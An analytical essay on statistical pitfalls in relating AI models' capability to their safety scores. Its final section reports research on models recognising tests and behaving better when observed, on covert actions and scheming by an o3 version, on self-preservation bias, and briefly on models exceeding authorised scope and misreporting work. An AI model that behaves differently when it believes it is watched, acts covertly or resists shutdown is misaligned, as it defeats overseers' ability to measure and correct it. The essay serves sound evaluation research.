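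Models also drop off the leaderboard over time. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without any announcement, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired. One of the site's stated reasons for retiring a model is that others are better and no more expensive. Panels of models still active on such a site would therefore tend to lack weak models, and the restricted range of capability would shrink any real correlation with safety.

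### Retraining after a bad result

A developer can also fix a model that fails a test. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later GPT-6 models. OpenAI adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol refuse high-risk requests after tests showed the models had become easier to jailbreak.

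Retraining affects the correlation differently from rejection, because the failing model stays in the panel with a better score. Suppose a company retrains every failing candidate until it just reaches the bar, without changing its capability:

- With a fixed bar at average safety, a pool correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.43. Rejecting the failures would have reduced it to 0.33.
- With a bar that rises with capability, unrelated scores end up with a correlation of 0.61. Rejecting the failures would have given 0.47.

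If retraining really improves behaviour, safety work is a mediator between capability and safety, and the positive correlation produced by a release bar that rises with capability accurately describes the public models. But a company that only rejects models hasn't made any model safer. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases by comparing public models, because every public model has passed the bar in both.

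Retraining can also raise a model's test score without improving its behaviour much, for instance if the developer trains it on examples that closely resemble the failed test. An independent test with different items would help show whether this has happened.

### Publishing only some scores

Developers can also distort the correlation by choosing which scores to publish, even if they don't change or withhold any model. Suppose every model has a true safety score of 70, and each test result includes random error with a standard deviation of 5. A rich developer tests its model ten times and publishes the best result, which will be about 78 on average. A poor developer tests its model once and publishes the result, which will be 70 on average. If the rich developer's models are more capable, capability and published safety scores will correlate even though every model is equally safe.

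Missing reports could have a similar effect. Fortune (2025) notes that Google and OpenAI both faced criticism in spring 2025 because model cards for their latest models were late or missing. A company may have been in a hurry, so this isn't evidence that the results were bad. But a researcher who relies on developers' own figures has to leave such models out, and the remaining models may not be typical.

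Researchers can solve this problem by running the same tests on every model and publishing all the results, as Wang and colleagues did for their panel. Gray Swan also promises to publish every result from its benchmarks. Neither approach helps with unreleased models, because outsiders usually can't test them.

### Which rule do developers follow?

The known cases best fit a fixed bar, at least for behaviours that a developer treats as grounds for blocking a launch. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work. Its gains in capability didn't make up for this, which is evidence against a pure trade-off rule.

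When a behaviour has no test that can block release, the release decision looks more like a trade-off. The clearest example is the GPT-4o update, where positive signals from users outweighed the experts' doubts. GPT-6.2 Astra may be another, since OpenAI released it even though it was worse than its predecessor at mentioning known obstacles.

Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards are some evidence that the bar for release rises with capability, but developers can meet the safeguard requirements by adding protection around a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools. A bar that rises this way would affect only tests of the whole system.

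Developers also want each flagship to be more capable than the last, so they probably have a minimum for capability too. If both minimums are fixed, selection would shrink a real correlation but wouldn't create one. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few cases from two companies, and most of the details come from the companies themselves or from press reports. Cases that make the news are also unlikely to be typical, because outsiders may never hear about it when a developer notices a problem early and quietly retrains the model.

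### What the scores of unreleased models would settle

A few missing models could change a published correlation substantially. Wang and colleagues found a rho of +0.34 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 41 models. Adding one unreleased model that was more capable and less resistant to jailbreaks than all 41 would lower rho to about +0.25, and adding five would lower it to −0.05. Few shelved models are likely to be this extreme, but nobody outside the companies knows how many models were shelved or what they scored.

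Developers could publish the capability and safety scores of every candidate model that reached safety testing, along with whether they released it and why. Researchers could then compare the correlation among all these candidates with that among released models. Singh and colleagues recommend something similar for Chatbot Arena. They want it to ban withdrawing scores and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

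The register would need a clear definition of a candidate, because a company may save hundreds of nearly identical versions during training. Counting only versions that went through a full set of safety tests would be a sensible start, though a company could then avoid disclosure by stopping the tests early. The register could also record when and why a company stopped testing a version.

Scores for rejected small models would be especially useful for showing whether developers use a fixed or a rising safety bar. Either bar would hold back a powerful model with poor safety scores, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but only the rising bar would let through a weak model with slightly below-average safety. If developers routinely release such weak models while shelving equally unsafe flagships, release decisions probably cause part of the positive correlation in public panels.

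## What happens when developers, training recipes and release dates are mixed?

Mixing models from several developers can make capability and safety rise together even if each developer's more capable models are less safe. In this invented example, three developers each release three models. All nine models are ranked together on capability and on safety, with 9 for the most capable or the safest.

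| Developer | Capability ranks | Safety ranks | Within-family rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | −1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 24, so the pooled correlation is 1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × 80) = +0.80. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The reversal happens because the developers differ from one another much more than each developer's own models do. Let $b_C$ be the share of the variation in capability ranks that lies between developers, and $b_S$ the same share for safety. Then

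$$\rho_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{b_C\,b_S}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_C)(1-b_S)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the developers' averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each developer's average. In the example, both shares are 0.9, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different decisions. In 27 of the 36 possible pairs of models, the more capable one is also the safer one, so a buyer who knows only the capability ranks is more likely to get the safer model by picking the more capable one. But if developer A replaces its weakest model with its strongest, its customers get a less safe model. The signs can also be reversed. If the developer with the most capable models did the least safety work, the pooled correlation could be −0.80 while every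 within-family correlation was +1.

Pooling results from different models can reverse a correlation that holds within each one. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests whether a measure of similarity between African languages predicts how well a model transfers the skill of spotting names in text from one language to another. The correlation (rho) was positive within each of the three models, at +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60, but it was −0.18 across all 396 combinations of language pair and model. The pooled correlation was negative because one model, AfriBERTa, had by far the highest similarity values and the lowest accuracy.

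Among the models that Wang and colleagues audited, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance within a family ranged from −0.40 to +0.80, so the pooled correlation of +0.34 describes none of the developers well.

### Related models are not independent observations

The usual margins of error for rho can be too narrow when a panel includes several models from one developer, because a single decision about training text or code can affect them all. Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can also spread behaviors between different companies' models.

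One way to look for shared origins is to compare models' mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the larger leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%.

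Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would mislead any model. But on the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size. The strongest models in a panel may therefore provide less independent evidence than the same number of weak ones.

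A company's name is an imperfect guide to a model's origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A researcher who grouped models by company would treat these two as unrelated.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied 150 small models whose training history they knew exactly. They started with 25 data recipes, each a collection of training text filtered and mixed in a particular way. For each recipe, they took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the text. The researchers then gave two copies of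 each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. The table shows how closely these failure patterns matched between pairs of models, after a correction for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average correlation of failure patterns |
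|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two versions of one pretrained model fail on almost the same jailbreaks, so including both in a panel adds little. Sharing only the data recipe has much less effect on which prompts succeed. The correlation between models' failures stays high even when their recipes are unrelated, partly because some jailbreaks work on nearly every model and some requests are easy for all of them to refuse.

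The data recipe matters more for how often a model fails overall. It accounts for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, though this estimate is rough, with a range of 12% to 70%. The pretraining run accounts for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The models' safety scores differed even though they all had the same size and the same safety training. If the recipes that give better safety scores also give better reasoning, capability and safety would be positively correlated across such models even if capability had no effect on behaviour.

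Models from the largest companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77 on average across 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but in earlier research the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Subtracting each company's average, as in the nine-model example, wouldn't remove a dependence that all the companies share.

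A simple formula gives a sense of how much evidence is lost. Suppose that capability and safety are unrelated and each developer has *m* models in a panel of *n*. Two models from the same developer correlate at *a* on capability and at *b* on safety. Rho then varies by chance about as much as it would with this many independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)ab}$$

With twelve developers and four models each, the panel has 48 models. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, it gives about as much information as 27 independent models. If both are 0.9, it gives as much as 14, barely more than the number of developers. Correlations that arise by chance would then usually fall between −0.55 and +0.55, compared with −0.29 and +0.29 for 48 independent models. The loss is small if each developer's models resemble one another on only one of the two scores, because the formula multiplies *a* by *b*.

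### Release date

Newer models tend to be more capable, and they also benefit from newer safety methods. If release date is the only thing that links capability and safety, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with date. For example, if date correlates with capability at 0.7 and with safety at 0.6, capability and safety will correlate at about 0.42 even though neither affects the other. That would be larger than the +0.34 correlation for jailbreak resistance in Wang and colleagues' audit.

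Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, measured how closely safety follows release date. They tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 by having them control a robot in a simulated hospital room. Each prompt described the room and the robot's eleven skills, then gave one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or return a plan. GPT-5.4 judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

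On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1% across models. Newer models violated them less often. In the table, a negative rho means that safety improved with release date or model size.

| Comparison with violation rate | Models | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, all models | 72 | −0.61 |
| Release date, closed models only | 26 | −0.40 |
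| Release date, open-weight models only | 46 | −0.46 |
| Number of parameters, open-weight models only | 46 | −0.36 |

The correlation with release date is stronger across all models than within either the closed or the open-weight group. Closed models were much safer, with a median violation rate of 23.7% against 72.8% for open-weight models. If the closed models also tended to be newer, pooling the groups would make progress look faster than it was in either one.

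Model size is a rough proxy for capability here, since larger models usually do better on hard tasks. Size correlates less strongly with safety than release date does, and Llama models still had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters.

Nakao and Takemoto also tested whether the models refused harmless versions of the same instructions. Across all 72 models, the rate of these unnecessary refusals was almost unrelated to the violation rate (rho = −0.10). Among the seven Claude models, however, rho was −0.89, and among the seven Gemini models it was −0.82. Within each family, models with lower violation rates tended to refuse more harmless instructions, a trade-off that is not visible when all the models are pooled. Nakao and Takemoto chose to examine these two families after noticing the pattern, so the result needs to be tested on other models.

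### Did developers stop mattering?

To separate size, date and family, Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each family its own starting level and estimates how much those levels vary:

$$\text{violation rate}=\mu+\beta_1\,\text{size}+\beta_2\,\text{date}+u_{\text{family}}+\text{error}$$

The analysis measured size on a logarithmic scale and expressed both size and release date in standard deviations. A model one standard deviation larger had a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a model one standard deviation newer had a rate 13.0 points lower. The estimated variation between families, $u_{\text{family}}$, was essentially zero, so on this estimate a model's family makes almost no difference after accounting for size and date.

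Other comparisons show large differences between developers. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the developer accounted for 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance that capability did not explain. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models with jailbreaks in ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsafe answer to 2.8% of the attacks and Mistral Large 3 to 98.8%. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a narrower spread, from 52.4% safe responses for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5, and no significant differences between models after correction for multiple comparisons.

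Several things could explain the near-zero estimate. The most important is that the regression covers only 45 open-weight models from four families, because the developers of closed models don't publish their size. The biggest gaps in the study involve the closed models:

| Family | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude | 13.5% |
| Gemini | 28.0% |
| GPT | 36.9% |
| Qwen | 63.4% |
| Gemma | 64.4% |
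| Llama | 80.7% |

The regression leaves out the three safest families. It contains no Claude models, so it can't explain why they violated the principles so much less often than Llama models.

Release date can also be confounded with model family. The Llama models in the study come from the Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series, all from 2024, whereas the Qwen and Gemma families include models from 2026. Suppose one family released all its models in 2024 with a violation rate of 80%, and another released all its models in 2026 with a rate of 60%. The data would fit a general improvement of 10 percentage points a year just as well as a permanent 20-point difference between the developers. A mixed-effects model would tend to attribute the difference to release date, because it assumes that family levels vary around a common average and can estimate that variation as zero. The real families overlap in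 time, so the problem is less severe than in this example, but it remains.

Four families are also too few to measure variation between families reliably. Individual models in the study scatter by about 15 percentage points around the regression's predictions. With that much scatter and 45 models in four equally large families, a rough calculation suggests that the estimated variation between families would be zero about a quarter of the time, even if the families truly differed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Nakao and Takemoto call their result suggestive rather than conclusive.

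The definition of a family might matter too. The study includes 14 medical versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, most of them from other organisations, and appears to count them with the family of the original model. Extra training made the UltraMedical models, built on Llama, violate the principles less often than the originals, but it made Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, also built on Llama, violate them more often. Seven of the 14 medical models were safer than their originals, as one would expect by chance. Combining several organisations' training recipes in one family increases the differences within it, which makes the differences between families look smaller.

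Release date could also explain part of the large developer effects found elsewhere. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability but not release date, so a developer whose models are mostly old could look careless. The results are compatible if a few closed-model developers really produce safer models and the open-weight families differ mainly in the age and size of their models.

### Language ability and jailbreaks

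XL-SafetyBench shows how differences between models can produce a correlation that disappears once those differences are removed. For each of ten countries, native speakers helped select 450 jailbreak prompts in the local language that refer to local platforms, laws and crimes. One South Korean example is a request for help with a fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay in place of monthly rent.

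Choi and colleagues also gave the ten leading models 500 academic questions in each language, taken from a multilingual version of MMLU. Each of the 100 model-language pairs then had a language-ability score and an attack success rate. The correlation between the two was −0.47, so attacks tended to succeed less often where ability was higher. This could suggest that models resist jailbreaks better in languages they understand better.

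The ten models differ in many ways besides language ability, though, and so do the ten countries. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time on average for the United States and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. Choi and colleagues therefore removed each model's average and each language's average from both scores. In Korean, for example, the calculation for two models looks like this:

| Model | Its average attack success | Expected in Korean | Actual in Korean | Difference |
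|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 55.1% | 45.3% | −9.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 58.0% | 74.2% | +16.2 points |

Attacks in Korean succeed 8 points more often than attacks overall, so each model's expected rate in Korean is its average plus 8 points. If language ability protected models, GPT-5.4 should also have an unusually high Korean exam score for its general level, and Gemini 3 Flash an unusually low one. Across all 100 pairs, there was almost no such pattern, and the correlation fell to −0.03.

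So most of the −0.47 came from general differences between models and between languages, not from models being safer in the languages they know best. However, the −0.03 is only weak evidence that language ability has no effect. The average exam score varied only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Once the model and language averages are removed, much of the remaining variation in ability scores is probably noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Some models' attack success rates also had little room to vary. Mistral Large 3's was between 96.7% and 100% in every country, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's never rose above 9.1%.

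Removing the averages doesn't always eliminate a correlation. Choi and colleagues also measured whether models notice a cultural taboo hidden in an ordinary request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye. The correlation with language ability was +0.84 before the adjustment and +0.23 after it.

Two models with similar ability in a language can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks in it. A.X-K1, a large Korean model, scored 82.4% on the Korean exam and GPT-5.4 scored 84.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Attacks in Korean succeeded 90.0% of the time against A.X-K1 and 45.3% against GPT-5.4.

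A few models can also account for much of a pooled correlation in this benchmark. Across the ten leading models, attack success and cultural awareness correlated at −0.74, so models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to identify more taboos. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was only −0.27 and could easily be chance. Much of the −0.74 comes from the three open-weight models, two of which did very badly on both tests.

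### One developer's models over time

Comparing successive models from one developer avoids mixing companies, but it doesn't separate capability from the other things that change between generations. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, newer Claude and GPT models had steadily lower violation rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from early 2024, violated the principles in 93.3% of cases, while the average for all the GPT models was 36.9%. The Gemini and Qwen families improved less clearly, and not with every release.

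Developers' own alignment tests don't show steady improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos 5.1 each did worse on such tests than an earlier, less capable model from its own developer.

Even a perfectly steady series would leave the cause open. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, with these invented scores:

| Year | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 |
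| 4 | 40 | 75 |

At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly:

- Each point of capability adds half a point of safety, and safety methods don't improve.
- Capability has no effect, and better safety methods add 5 points a year.
- Each point of capability removes half a point of safety, and better safety methods add 10 points a year.

If the first explanation is right, a much more capable model should be safer even if the developer stopped improving its safety methods, whereas under the third it would be less safe. More years of the same pattern wouldn't help distinguish the explanations, because capability and release date would keep rising together. That would require the developer to break the pattern, for instance by releasing a small model late or training two models of different sizes with the same recipe.

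Developers can also change several parts of a training recipe at once. A new generation of models might be trained on cleaner text, with more reinforcement learning and new refusal examples. If safety improves, comparing generations doesn't show which change was responsible, or whether the same change also raised capability.

Scores in successive system cards can also change when the models behave the same way, because a developer may add harder scenarios or replace the judge between reports. Nakao and Takemoto avoided this by running one fixed test of 270 instructions on old and new models. But they turned off extended reasoning for nearly all the models, so the results for recent models may not reflect how those models behave in normal use.

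Higher scores may also mean that a model is more cautious rather than that its judgement is better. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless hospital instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than the other Claude models. In a series that tracked only violations, this added caution would look like progress.

### Size within one family

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) covers 63 base models from 16 families and claims that capability and truthfulness work against each other in small models and support each other in large ones. The paper has a single author and makes strong claims, including that its diagnostic can classify a model from public scores alone.

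Amin compared scores on two benchmarks across Pythia, a family of eight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The correlation was −0.989, so the larger models scored higher on HellaSwag but repeated more misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of +0.70 between TruthfulQA scores and capability across 27 base models from several families. The signs differ partly because a correlation across a mixed group of larger models measures something different from a correlation within one family of mostly small models.

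Almost any two scores that change steadily with model size will correlate about as strongly as these do (−0.989). If one score rises by a few points at each size and the other falls by a few, the correlation will be close to −1 whether or not the two are directly connected. The eight models are therefore good evidence that both scores follow size, but much weaker evidence that better reasoning makes a model less truthful.

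Amin calculates a critical size for each family, above which the two scores rise together. It ranges from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. For Pythia, it is 3.5 billion, with a range of 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Phi and Qwen3 show no conflict at any tested size, and Amin explains this by placing their critical size at or below the smallest model tested. That explanation makes the theory hard to disprove with families whose smallest model is already moderately large. His main independent confirmation, that the OLMo models fall exactly on the predicted boundary, is also weaker than it seems because he used OLMo's scores to set that boundary.

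The abstract adds that the cooperation between abilities "extends to the frontier", with a correlation of +0.72 across 34 models from ten companies. This correlation is between scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Both measure capability, not truthfulness, so a positive correlation is unsurprising, and most of the scores come from the developers. The tests, the models and the way of grouping them all differ between −0.989 and +0.72, so comparing the two figures can't show that a conflict between capability and truthfulness turned into cooperation as models grew.

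### Dividing both scores by the same number

Amin also argues that the conflict in small models comes from their width, the number of values a model uses to represent each piece of text internally. When he divides both scores by width to test this, the Pythia correlation goes from −0.989 to +0.963, and the correlations in four other families also become strongly positive.

Dividing two scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation by itself. In this invented example, reasoning rises and truthfulness falls by the same amounts at every step, so their correlation is −1:

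| Model | Width (smallest = 1) | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | 40 | 36 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| Small | 2 | 50 | 33 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 60 | 30 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Large | 8 | 70 | 27 | 8.8 | 3.4 |

After the division, the correlation is +0.99. Width grows eightfold while neither score doubles, so both divided scores mostly track 1/width. If all four models scored 50 on reasoning and 30 on truthfulness, the divided scores would still correlate at +1.

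On a logarithmic scale, dividing becomes subtracting. If *c*, *s* and *w* are the logarithms of capability, safety and width, the covariance of the divided scores is

$$\text{Cov}(c-w,\;s-w)=\text{Cov}(c,s)-\text{Cov}(c,w)-\text{Cov}(s,w)+\text{Var}(w)$$

The last term is always positive, and it dominates when width varies much more than the scores do. This is likely in any model family that covers a wide range of sizes, because width can keep growing while benchmark scores can't exceed 100%.

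Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing divisor can produce a false positive correlation. For support, he cites a separate experiment in which he replaced the final step that turns one Pythia model's internal values into output. At 1 billion parameters, the similarity between the model's internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at this step, and a wider version of the step raised it to 0.805. This experiment avoids the shared divisor and is better evidence that width matters. But it compares internal representations in one model, not test scores, so it can't confirm that the correlations of about +0.96 describe a real relationship.

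The same problem can arise when researchers divide capability and safety scores by parameter count, training cost or price to compare models of different sizes fairly. A scatter plot of capability per dollar against safety per dollar would tend to slope upwards because dividing by a low price gives cheap models high values on both axes. Researchers can avoid the division by comparing the original scores of models of similar size or price.

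## Do more capable models look safer because they recognise tests?

Some recent models probably look safer than they are because they recognise tests, but the evidence doesn't show that this is why stronger models often score as safer. For that to be the reason, more capable models would have to recognise tests more often and behave better when they do. There is fairly good evidence for the first condition among the leading closed models, but the evidence for the second is mixed.

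### How recognition can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, three models misbehave in 5% of the tests they recognise. In the other tests, they behave as they do in ordinary use.

| Model | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in use | Misbehaviour measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 20% | 18.5% |
| Medium | 40% | 25% | 17.0% |
| Strong | 70% | 30% | 12.5% |

The strong model's measured rate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%. It looks like the safest of the three, although it is the least safe in use.

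The order reverses only if more capable models recognise more of the tests and recognition changes their behaviour. If each model recognised 40% of the tests, the measured rates would be 14%, 17% and 20%. The order would be right, but the gap between the weak and strong models would shrink from 10 points to 6. If recognition didn't change behaviour, the measured rates would be the true rates however often the models recognised the tests.

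Recognising a test can also make a capable model look less safe. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Does recognition rise with capability?

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in transcripts drawn from a collection of 746. They measured how likely a model was to rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

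Some of these differences are small compared with the errors the method can introduce. Asking every model the same questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's gain, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. The source of the real-use transcripts also matters. Every model rated Claude's transcripts as less test-like than those of GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this, but the scores above don't include it.

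Studies of open-weight models have reached different conclusions about whether larger models recognise tests better. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of 15 models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, on test prompts and real-use prompts. They report that the difference grows with model size along a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies it by the same factor. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, and suspected that these models had seen test data in training.

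Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, checked that suspicion and found no sign that Qwen 2.5 models had memorised the test. Across 11 models, the signal didn't rise steadily with size:

- In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and stood at 0.730 at 32 billion.
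- In Google's Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. When Manek asked the Gemma models directly, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

So the power law looked more general than it was because the study excluded a model family that didn't fit it. But Manek's models are small and fairly old, and their results are weak evidence about the much stronger closed models.

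The best evidence for the first condition follows one model through training, which removes differences between developers. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an experimental version of o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at capability, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI added that this rate stayed at zero on capability tests, and that reasoning about graders and oversight more broadly became more common on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because the length hardly changed in one of the scenarios. More recent training runs at OpenAI also showed an increase.

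However, the increase might come from how the models were trained rather than from their capability. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for satisfying a grader, which could teach it to think about graders.

### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

One way to find out is to edit a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) summarises results presented by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, in which deleting remarks about being in a test led to more covert harmful behaviour and inserting them led to less.

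Yet o3's behaviour did not improve as its recognition of tests grew during capability training. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey that decides which upgrades it gets, then has to give a safety board an honest copy. OpenAI found that the rate of misaligned actions in this scenario fluctuated but ended close to where it began. In many other scenarios, the rate rose or stayed high. A model can recognise an alignment test and still misjudge what the test rewards, for instance by deciding that it should follow every instruction.

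The size of the increase also limits how much it could have changed the scores. Suppose o3 never misbehaved in tests it said it recognised, and its other behaviour stayed the same. The rise from 2% to 20.6% would then have cut its measured misbehaviour by about a fifth. A larger improvement would need another cause, or recognition that o3 didn't mention.

OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warns that the results "may be confounded by increased situational awareness". For test recognition to explain the whole drop, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved.

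Anthropic has tested the second condition by suppressing its models' internal signs of recognition and measuring their behaviour again. The first published case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Apollo couldn't rule out that recognition was partly responsible for the model's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). When Anthropic suppressed the signs, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. But in every attempt, it still behaved at least about as well as Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and usually better, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Recognition had raised its scores, but it doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement over the older models.

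Later results are similar. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of tests led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly going along with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Other tests showed little effect. The method reduced the model's written mentions of tests more than its unspoken recognition of them, so the true effect could be larger.

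Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" for Opus 4.8 as well, and uses almost the same words for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. Sonnet 5 doesn't fit well with the idea that models score as safer because they recognise tests. Anthropic found that it mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did, but it scored as less aligned than Anthropic's more capable Opus and Mythos models.

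These experiments are the most direct evidence available on leading models, but one company ran them all on its own products. The description "modest" also doesn't give researchers a number to subtract from a safety score before comparing developers.

An outside experiment, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), tested Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model, for a bias towards its own survival. Inducing test recognition cut the rate of biased answers from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing it hardly changed the rate. One plausible reason is that the model showed signs of recognition in only 0.8% of its answers to begin with, which left little to suppress. DeepSeek-R1 showed such signs in 10.1% of its answers, yet its rate of biased answers was still 51.1%.

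Better behaviour in a recognised test can still reflect how a model behaves outside tests. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may consider whether a request is a test as part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Recognising a test might also remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. In either case, suppressing recognition would remove part of the model's ordinary judgement and make it look less safe than it is in real use.

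### Recognition that models don't mention

Counting only the answers in which a model mentions a test underestimates how often it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones. But in an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of recognition. The internal signal for a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

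One of the six was Nemotron 49B, the model from the self-preservation experiment. Although it was the largest, it gave a hint in only 0.17% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six. Correcting safety scores using only what models write would therefore barely change the scores of models that rarely give hints.

Evaluators may also withhold results when a model recognises their tests. When Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic assumed that the model recognised these scenarios even when it didn't say so, and chose not to publish the full results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned tests too often. If more capable models recognise more tests, their results will be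 missing from comparisons more often.

### What behaviour in real use can add

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi argues that Sonnet 4.5 improved even in parts of the evaluation where its situation was identical to one it could face in real use. The model could hardly have recognised these as tests, which is good evidence that recognition wasn't the main cause of its improvement, though thezvi also thinks that recognition had some effect in many of the tests.

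Another check is to look at real use. OpenAI searched samples of its own traffic for reasoning about graders and oversight, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These rates are far lower than those in the alignment tests, although they come from different models. If a model behaves well mainly when it thinks about graders, its test results could be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

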